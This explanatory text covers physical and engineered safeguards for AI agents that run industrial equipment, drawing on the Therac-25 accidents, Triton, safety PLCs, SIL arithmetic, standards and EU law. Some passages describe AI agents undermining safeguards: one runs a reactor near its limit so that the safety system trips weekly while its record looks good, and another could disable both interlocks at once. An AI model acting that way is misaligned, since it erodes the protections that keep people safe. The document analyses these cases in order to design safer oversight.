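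On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the letter, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. But the software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. One part of the program then positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Apparently, nothing in the software checked whether the two matched.

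When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors, so the dose reading was far too low. The software treated the fault as a minor pause, which an operator could clear with one key. She pressed it, as she had after many harmless pauses, and the machine fired again. The patient, who died five months later, had been prescribed a dose of 180 rads. According to Leveson and Turner, later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

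AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died of the overdose within three weeks. The clinic's physicist then worked with her until they could produce the malfunction at will, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed. An AI agent can correct an entry in well under 8 seconds, so it might have triggered the fault more often than any human operator did.

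The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that a Therac-20 there blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The problem then stopped for months. The students made unusual corrections at the keyboard, and Borger found that some of these triggered the error behind the Tyler overdoses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt.

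This comparison is unusually strong evidence for independent hardware, because the same error occurred on both machines and the circuits kept the older one safe. It does not explain all six accidents, since Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors, if any, caused the three overdoses before those in Tyler. They also warn against blaming software alone and criticise AECL for weak follow-up of incident reports, poor software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates.

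The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, had a different cause: a software interlock failed. The program checked the turntable's position only when a certain counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. Someone who tested the button 100 times at random moments would have had about a two-in-three chance of never finding the error:

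(255 ÷ 256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68

The patient should have received 86 rads in all and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended that AECL add a separate device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked the company to install one. AECL announced the device in February 1987, after four more overdoses. An interlock using it would probably have prevented the last of these, because the turntable was in a position meant for use with the beam off. It might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was apparently in a valid position but the beam was set for the other mode.

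To protect the Tyler patients, the machine needed an interlock that measured the radiation itself. AECL eventually added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold. AECL also added a hardware interlock for the turntable and made operators re-enter the whole prescription after a dose fault instead of pressing one key.

Engineers continued to replace hardware with software after the accidents. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

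### Emergency stops

Emergency stops work only for dangers that develop slowly enough for a person to notice and react. The Therac-25's treatment rooms had emergency switches, but nobody could press one in time to interrupt a dose that lasted less than a second. An emergency stop must also override every other command, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

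| Category | How the machine stops | Where it works well | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | A small robot arm with brakes that engage when the power goes off | A heavy centrifuge, which may coast for minutes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | A centrifuge or a fast robot arm | A machine whose motor drive is faulty and cannot brake |
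| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | A routine pause in which a robot has to hold a load | An emergency, because the machine could start moving again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. An engineer has to choose between them before an emergency, based on the machine. For example, cutting the power to a robot's electric gripper could make it drop whatever it is holding.

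### When an agent loses its permission

Withdrawing an agent's permission is not a stop of any category because, like the expiry of a token, it does not close a valve that is already open. It also prevents the agent from closing the valve.

Stopping equipment the moment it loses authorisation may not be safe. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that interrupting a physical action midway can create new risks, and advises engineers to approve exit states for robots in advance. An exit state is the condition the equipment should move to when it loses authorisation. For the tank, this might mean a closed inlet and an open drain. A robot arm carrying a pan of hot oil might put the pan down in a marked place before stopping.

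The safe way to shut down equipment can change during a task. Before an operator adds the last ingredient, a chemical reactor may be able to stop immediately, but afterwards it may need hours of stirring and cooling. The PLC or the robot's own controller should therefore store a shutdown procedure for each stage, so that the equipment can reach a safe state without the agent or the network.

An agent may also lose permission when there is no physical hazard, for example because its credentials expire while the process is running normally. An emergency stop could then ruin a batch or strain the equipment for no benefit. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points during tests and comparing the equipment's response with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. Even an approved way of stopping can be wrong for the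 situation, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

### Springs, weights and overflow pipes

Some protection does not use electricity at all. In a basic relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in a pressure vessel. When the pressure pushes on the disc harder than the spring does, the disc lifts and the contents escape to a safe place. The valve opens at

pressure = spring force ÷ area of the disc

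A relief valve whose spring pushes with 1,000 newtons on a disc of 10 square centimetres opens at 1,000 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar above the pressure outside. An agent could turn the heater to full power and close every outlet, and the valve would still open at that pressure. *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column…*, by the consultancy Kenexis, notes that malicious software cannot change the physical properties of a spring. The valve does have to be large enough to relieve the pressure, and according to Kenexis, the American code for pressure vessels requires distillation columns to have relief valves that can handle any conceivable cause of overpressure.

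A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine in a similar way. In a common design, a spring holds a small weight inside the rotating shaft. The force needed to hold the weight in place rises with the square of the speed, so at 10% above normal speed it is 1.1² = 1.21 times as large. A spring set to give way at that force lets the weight move outwards and strike a lever, which releases a latch and shuts off the steam.

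The tank could have an overflow pipe at the 9,500-litre level, wide enough to carry 60 litres a second to a safe place. Like the spillway that Taum Sauk lacked, it would work even if every sensor, valve and program failed.

### Cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory promotes this kind of protection for the US Department of Energy under the name cyber-informed engineering. Engineers begin with the worst physical outcomes, work out how a digital fault or attack could cause them, and change the design so that it cannot or so that it does less damage. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, borrow a ranking from workplace safety, with the most effective measures first:

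1. Eliminate the digital function that could cause the harm.
2. Substitute something less dangerous.
3. Add an engineered control, such as a manual override.
4. Set a policy or procedure.
5. Protect people or equipment from the consequences.

Hazards can rarely be eliminated, so safety depends heavily on engineered controls. Wright and Sachs warn that these controls must not depend on a digital mechanism. An override button that sends its signal through the same PLC as the agent's commands would not meet this condition.

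Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, argue that engineered controls can limit the damage even after information security has failed. They describe three types, each of which could protect the tank:

- **Direct replacement** puts a physical mechanism in place of digital logic. A float could close the inlet through a lever, as in a toilet cistern, with no PLC involved.
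- **Redundancy** adds a physical mechanism alongside the digital logic. The PLC and the float could each close the inlet independently.
- **A boundary mechanism** acts only at a physical threshold, behind limits set in software. The PLC could stop filling at 8,500 litres, with the float switch as a backstop at 9,000.

Kenexis' *Spring-Based Cybersecurity* describes a redundant design that splits the signal from a temperature sensor. One copy can go to the digital safety system and the other to a simple relay, which can operate the pressure-release valve by cutting power to the valve's control circuit. Kenexis calls the relay path hack-proof, but both paths use the same sensor, so a false reading could defeat both.

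Some engineered controls only delay damage. Emerson Automation Experts' *True Cybersecurity Relies on Quality Engineering* describes a proposed relay for a water pumping station that would let through one command every 20 minutes, so that staff could take the equipment offline before an intruder did serious damage. Like other rate limits, the relay might also delay a command that corrects a mistake.

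The method can change a whole design as well as add devices to it. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Case Study of an Integrated Hydrogen Generation Plant* (Eggers, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2021) reports a week-long review of plans for a hydrogen plant that would take heat from a nuclear power station. The reviewers found that wrongly opening a new steam valve could disturb the reactor, and they recommended completely separating the two plants' control functions, including their data connections, so that the hydrogen plant's demand for heat could not change the flow of steam. The study covered an early design, so it shows that the method can find such hazards but not how well the finished plant would resist them.

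The approach also exposes a weakness in how engineers calculate risk. Suppose the tank's PLC and its interlock each fail to stop the filling 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail together only 1 time in 1,000,000.

Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent failures, or the failure of a very dependable safeguard. But an intruder can cause several failures on purpose. An agent with permission to change both the PLC and the interlock could disable both through one mistake, such as applying the wrong level limit to each. The figure of one in a million holds only if nothing can affect both safeguards at once.

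### False shutdowns, bypasses and neglected parts

Interlocks can stop equipment when nothing is wrong. These stops cost money and can make people ignore real warnings. At one clinic, the Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

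Better sensing can reduce false shutdowns without much loss of protection. A common arrangement, which Lampe and Gold suggest for detecting abnormal readings, uses three sensors and acts when any two agree. If each sensor independently misses a real danger 1% of the time, the chance that at least two miss it is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400

That is far better than the 1 in 50 for Taum Sauk's arrangement, in which both probes had to get wet. A single faulty sensor still cannot stop the plant. The disadvantage is the cost of buying and maintaining a third sensor.

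Technicians sometimes have to bypass an interlock to test or repair equipment, which is dangerous if they forget to restore it or run the machine while it is bypassed. Eggers and colleagues give the example of a turbine whose digital control system fails to stop it while its mechanical overspeed trip is disabled. A bypass is safer if it needs a physical key, shows a warning light and expires after a set time, and if another safeguard protects the equipment in the meantime. An agent should not be able to activate a bypass, especially if its task is to keep production running.

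Mechanical parts also fail. A float can stick, a relief valve can corrode or clog, and a spring can weaken. These devices may go years without having to act, so a fault can stay hidden until the device is needed. Plants therefore have to test them regularly, which may mean stopping production.

A working sensor can fail to protect a system if it is badly placed, as at Taum Sauk, or if poor wiring makes its signal ambiguous. The Therac-25 used three small switches to report the turntable's position. When AECL investigated the Hamilton overdose, it found that one broken connection could make the computer misread that position.

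For some hazards, no simple physical condition separates safe from dangerous. Users of the Therac-25 also complained of design problems that underdosed patients by 10% to 30%. A circuit that detects an intense pulse cannot catch an underdose, which may leave a tumour alive. No ordinary switch could have detected that Claude Opus 5.5 was putting a pear on the plate of someone with an allergy.

Other hazards can be measured, but only by combining several readings. The highest safe pressure in a reactor may depend on its temperature and on how far the reaction has progressed, and a spring-loaded valve that opens at one fixed pressure cannot adjust for either. Protecting against such a hazard usually requires a controller that can calculate the safe limit from those readings.

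## Safety PLCs and the place of AI in safety functions

A safety instrumented system can make this calculation and act on the result. Engineers keep its sensors, safety PLC and shut-off valves separate from ordinary control, so it can bring the process to a safe state even if the ordinary PLC, a human operator or an AI agent is at fault.

### From sensor to shut-off valve

Suppose a reactor can safely hold 12 bar at up to 150 °C, and the safe pressure falls by 0.1 bar for each degree above that. At 170 °C the limit is

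12 − 0.1 × (170 − 150) = 10 bar

An agent raises the temperature setpoint, and the reactor reaches 170 °C and 10.5 bar. A relief valve set to open at 12 bar stays shut. The safety instrumented system acts in four steps:

1. Its own sensors send the pressure and temperature to the safety PLC.
2. The safety PLC calculates the limit and compares it with the pressure.
3. Because the pressure is too high, the safety PLC cuts the current to a valve on the feed pipe, and a spring closes the valve. It also opens the cooling water.
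4. The feed valve stays shut until a person finds the cause and resets the system.

The agent's commands do not pass through the safety PLC, so the agent cannot overrule it.

An ordinary PLC could run the same program. The difference lies mainly in what happens when the PLC itself develops a fault.

| | Ordinary PLC | Typical safety PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Processor fault | May leave an output stuck at its last value | Detects most faults and moves its outputs to a preset safe state |
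| Output fault | May stay hidden until the output has to change | Brief test pulses check that each output can still switch off |
| Program changes | Routine | Need a key or password, then a new round of tests |
| Evidence of quality | The manufacturer's own tests | An independent body's certificate for safety use |

Many safety PLCs contain two or three processors that run the same program and compare results. Sensors can vote in a similar way. The table assumes, as before, that each sensor independently misses a real danger 1% of the time. It also assumes a 1% chance of a false signal when there is no danger.

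| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either of which can stop the process | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors that must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Only two-out-of-three voting improves on a single sensor in both columns. It also lets technicians repair one sensor while the other two keep protecting the plant.

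These figures depend on the sensors failing independently. At Taum Sauk the pipes that held the pressure sensors came loose, so a vote among those sensors would probably have confirmed the false water level. Voting between processors also cannot correct a programming mistake, because every processor runs the same program. Engineers call such a mistake a systematic failure, as opposed to the random failure of a part that wears out.

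### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards set the usual requirements for these systems. IEC 61508 covers functional safety in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both grade each protective function by its safety integrity level (SIL), using a measure that depends on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent |
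|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

To qualify for a level, a system must have a low failure rate and also meet the standards' rules for design, testing and maintenance. These rules are needed because failure rates for worn-out parts don't account for programming mistakes.

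The failures that matter most are dangerous ones that stay hidden until a test or a real emergency, such as a valve that has rusted open. For a single channel, meaning one sensor, one safety PLC and one valve, engineers use this approximation:

average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The division by two reflects the time since the last test. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is close to zero. It then rises steadily until the next test, so its average is half its final value. If the channel has 0.02 such failures a year and technicians test it yearly, the result is

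0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01

The channel therefore fails on about 1 demand in 100, which just misses SIL 2. If a demand occurs once in ten years and nothing else would prevent the accident, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or about one accident in 1,000 years

Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 12,000 years.

The parts of a channel rarely contribute equally. Suppose the sensor contributes 0.006 of the 0.02 rate, the safety PLC 0.001 and the valve 0.013. A perfect safety PLC would reduce the total only to 0.019, so the plant should spend its money on the valve.

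Three such channels with two-out-of-three voting do much better. Any of three pairs could fail together, and the average probability for each pair is 0.02² ÷ 3, which gives a total of about 0.0004. But if 1 failure in 20 disables all three channels at once, these shared failures add

0.02 × 0.05 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.0005

which is more than all the independent failures combined. A fourth channel of the same kind would do little about them.

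### When demands become frequent

The approximation assumes that demands are rare compared with tests. If the single channel faced a demand every week, multiplying as before would give 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 accidents a year, or about one every two years. The actual rate could not exceed about one every 50 years, because the channel fails only that often and each failure can cause only one accident before somebody discovers and repairs it.

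With weekly demands, a failure almost always meets a demand before the yearly test can reveal it. Nearly every failure then causes an accident, and the accident rate approaches the failure rate. If demands arrive at random, with an average of n between tests, the share of failures that lead to an accident is

1 − (1 − e⁻ⁿ) ÷ n

The table applies this to the channel with yearly tests.

| Demands | Accidents according to the simple multiplication | Accidents according to the fuller formula |
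|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | One in 1,000 years | One in about 1,030 years |
| Once a year | One in 100 years | One in about 136 years |
| Once a month | One in 8 years | One in about 55 years |
| Once a week | One in 2 years | One in about 51 years |

More frequent testing no longer helps much. With monthly tests and weekly demands, the channel would still allow about one accident in 65 years.

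The safety integrity level (SIL) can stay the same despite this change. The channel was SIL 1 for rare demands, and its rate of 0.02 failures a year, or about 2.3 per million hours, is also within SIL 1 for frequent demands. Accidents still become about 20 times as frequent with the same equipment.

An AI agent could cause such a change without breaking any rule. Suppose human operators have kept the reactor well below its pressure limit, and the safety system has had to act about once a decade. The plant's managers then tell an agent to increase output. The agent finds that the reaction runs faster near the limit, so it runs the reactor there, and the pressure crosses the limit about once a week. Each time, the safety system shuts the feed and nobody is hurt. The agent's record looks good, but it has undermined the original safety case, which assumed one demand on the safety system every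 ten years.

People can make the same mistake, as the pipeline company at Bellingham did when it accepted an entrance valve that closed more than once a week.

Plants can guard against this by counting demands on the safety system and comparing the count with the number assumed in their safety case. They can also keep the agent's limits well inside the point at which the safety system acts. If the process needs to run close to that point, engineers have to redesign the protection for frequent demands.

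### Triton

These calculations account for equipment wearing out but not for tampering. In 2017 the intruders behind the Triton malware reached the safety instrumented system of the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the intruders had reached the company's office network by May. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which stopped the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. On 4 August six safety controllers shut the refinery down again for ten days. The second shutdown caused no physical damage but cost about $938,000 in revenue.

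The refinery stopped safely because the controllers' redundant processors compared their programs and the comparison failed. Designers include this kind of check mainly to catch faulty hardware, but here it also caught tampering. Relying on it to detect tampering would be unwise, since more careful intruders might leave no discrepancy.

Mostia (2018), in *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, lists several ways the safety system had lost its independence. It shared engineering terminals with the ordinary control system and could be reached from the internet. Staff had also left a switch on the safety PLC in the position that allows program changes. All three lapses concern connections and working habits, not the quality of the safety PLC. Mostia, a safety engineer, was writing to a mailing list, so the account carries less weight than a full investigation.

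Specialists disagree about how close the refinery came to disaster. The security company Dragos believes the attack could have caused major damage and deaths. Mostia called a newspaper report making a similar claim misleading, because disabling a safety system does not by itself cause an explosion. A dangerous condition would also have had to arise before the next test, and the relief valves and other protection would have had to fail.

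If a dangerous condition arises by chance once in ten years, the probability of one during the two months between the shutdowns is

0.1 × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.7%

This supports Mostia's point, but only if the intruders could not affect the process in other ways. Intruders who also controlled the ordinary PLCs could cause a dangerous condition themselves instead of waiting for one to arise by chance. Mechanical protection would then matter most, because it does not share software with either system.

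Safeguards close to the equipment therefore still need information security. A safety PLC can stop a harmful command from any sender, but only if nobody has changed the PLC itself. The key switch at Petro Rabigh was a simple form of access control, and it has an advantage over a password because an AI agent cannot turn a key in a cabinet, whatever login it has. A separate terminal for the safety system would also keep an agent that maintains the ordinary control software away from the safety program.

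The refinery's engineers might also have discovered the intruders two months earlier if they had treated the first shutdown as a possible attack. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant made a similar mistake eight years later.

The standards assign part of this work to security specialists. According to the British Standards Institution's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to other standards for the security measures.

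### Should AI make safety decisions?

Every part of a conventional safety function follows rules that an engineer can read. CISA and its partners write in their December 2025 guidance that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

The agencies' main reason is reliability. A language model can produce a plausible but false answer or reading. Developers usually build some randomness into its output, so the same input can lead to different answers. The agencies also warn that AI models may become less accurate as a plant changes, and that it may be hard to establish after a failure why a model made a decision.

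This advice is easy to accept for the reactor. The safety PLC calculates a limit of 10 bar every time it receives a temperature of 170 °C. A good language model would probably give the same answer nearly every time, but it would be slower, harder to check and no more accurate, and it would add a way to fail without adding any protection.

The phrase "AI such as" leaves some doubt about how far the warning extends. The agencies define AI broadly enough to include some conventional safety instrumented systems, and one of their examples is a small pre-trained model that helps a controller maintain a known safe state, so they can't mean to rule out all AI in safety. The warning probably applies to language models and other systems with the same weaknesses.

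The case for AI is stronger when the hazard is hard to measure. A laser scanner measures how far away an object is but cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. Software trained on images often can. Stackpole (2026), in *Autonomy Demands Safety*, describes AI as driving changes in safety systems as people and machines work together more closely.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the software fails to recognise a person, and the brakes do not engage. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

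The example is a warning, but it also suggests why a company might want such a brake. Suppose a driver alone fails to notice 1 in 1,000 people who step out, and the brake misses 1 in 20 of those the driver misses. Together they miss 1 in 20,000. A brake that misses 1 in 20 would reach SIL 1 at best, but it would still prevent 95% of the collisions that would happen without it.

The benefit depends on the driver staying alert, which the operator of Uber's test car at Tempe did not do. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses. If the driver comes to trust the brake and overlooks 1 person in 100, the two together miss 1 in 2,000, which is still better than having no brake. If the driver overlooks 1 in 20, they miss 1 in 400, which is worse. These figures hold only if the driver and brake fail independently, but a dark corner could hide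 a person from both.

It also matters whether the AI can only add protection or can also remove it. A camera that slows a robot when it recognises a person, while a conventional scanner still stops the robot at a fixed distance, can make the robot safer. The camera's mistakes reduce production somewhat. A camera that lets the robot keep moving when it classifies the object ahead as a pallet is far more dangerous, because one wrong classification, like the one suspected in Goseong, removes the protection. Companies have a strong commercial reason to want the second kind, because it avoids unnecessary stops.

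### How much testing would be enough?

The maker of an AI sensing system could try to prove the system's reliability by testing. For a safety function that is rarely called on, SIL 2 requires fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands. By the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for trials of AI agents, showing this would take about 300 tests without a failure, and SIL 3 would take about 3,000.

These are manageable numbers, but a system that detects people in a busy warehouse faces frequent demands. SIL 2 then means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the test would need

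3 × 1,000,000 = 3,000,000 hours, or about 340 years

without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 forklifts could collect that in about four months of continuous running.

It is harder to show that the tests resemble future use. Three million hours of testing in well-lit warehouses provide little evidence of how the model will respond to a worker crouching in a dark one. If the developer updates the model, the earlier hours become weaker evidence, because the new version may make different mistakes.

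Voting among copies of an AI model helps less than voting among ordinary sensors. Three copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake about an unusual scene, so all three may fail to detect a person. Combining a camera with a sensor that works differently, such as a laser scanner or radar, gives better protection.

Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by Anton Alexeev, an engineer at the consultancy, treats the amount of testing as an open question. Alexeev would consider learned software ready for safety use around the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. This is one engineer's opinion, but the comparison is apt, because even an app that is right 99% of the time would be unsafe to rely on when choosing mushrooms to eat.

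### What the standards allow

The standards are moving towards a limited role for AI. The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still current. The International Electrotechnical Commission closed voting on Part 1 of the third edition on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026) but still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

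The new edition sorts AI software into three classes. Roughly, engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. A large language model would probably belong in class III. The draft of Part 1 applies to class I, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software, although its safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft of Part 3, on software (BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*), also lists class III, so the published edition may need to resolve the difference.

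Even the new edition of Part 1 contains little detail about AI. According to IEC's summary, the additions on AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard analysis and references to outside guidance.

IEC 61511 has changed less. The set that IEC (2026) began selling in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. Anyone who wants to use AI in a process plant's safety function therefore has to look elsewhere for guidance.

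The main source of that guidance has been a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It covers three ways in which AI and safety functions can meet:

- AI can work inside a safety function, like the forklift's brake.
- A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, like the safety PLC on the reactor.
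- AI can help engineers design a safety function, for example by drafting a program for a safety PLC.

The second arrangement fits most AI agents because it does not require anyone to prove that the agent is reliable. In the third, the AI never touches the running plant, but a mistake in the program it writes would be a systematic failure that every processor would repeat. Engineers therefore need to check the program as thoroughly as if a person had written it.

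ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds this report. It keeps the same three uses and, according to BSI, adds the use of AI to verify safety functions and general advice on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. As a technical specification, it can set requirements, whereas a technical report only informs. Part 3, which gives worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it in April 2026.

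Robot makers also have ISO 10218:2025, whose rules on distance and force apply whether or not AI chooses the movements.

### European law

In the European Union, two laws govern what a company must do before it sells AI for a safety function. The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both in July 2026. The table shows the resulting dates.

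| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in listed uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in many other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

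Machinery has its own row because the Omnibus removed it from the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The change came at short notice and was long contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from KAN, the German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work.

Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European trade union movement, object that workers' protection will be uncertain until the Commission acts. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but standards cannot guarantee protection that the law does not require. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* takes the more favourable view that the law has moved the protection rather than dropped it.

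Both descriptions are partly right. Other products with AI safety components also have to wait until August 2028, but their requirements are already in the AI Act, while those for machinery depend on a text that the Commission still has to adopt.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in the meantime, although no standards yet explain how AI can meet them. As adopted in 2023, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* sets several requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, a physical limit that access control cannot provide. An independent body must assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. It is less clear whether this requirement covers a model that stops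 learning before the machine goes on sale.

The regulation also requires these machines to keep data on safety decisions for a year. That would partly address the complaint about the forklift's missing record, but the data are kept for national authorities to request, so the driver might never see them.

The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The definition can therefore cover AI agents that were never meant to protect anyone. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

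Suppose a water company uses an agent to run its pumps with less electricity. The agent's purpose is efficiency, which does not make it a safety component. But it does count as one if a wrong command could flood a street or contaminate the supply, whatever its stated purpose. The developer might argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody because the company's interlocks would stop the pumps before anyone came to harm. The definition of a safety component does not settle whether regulators should accept that argument. If they do, they will need to ask how often the agent triggers the interlocks.
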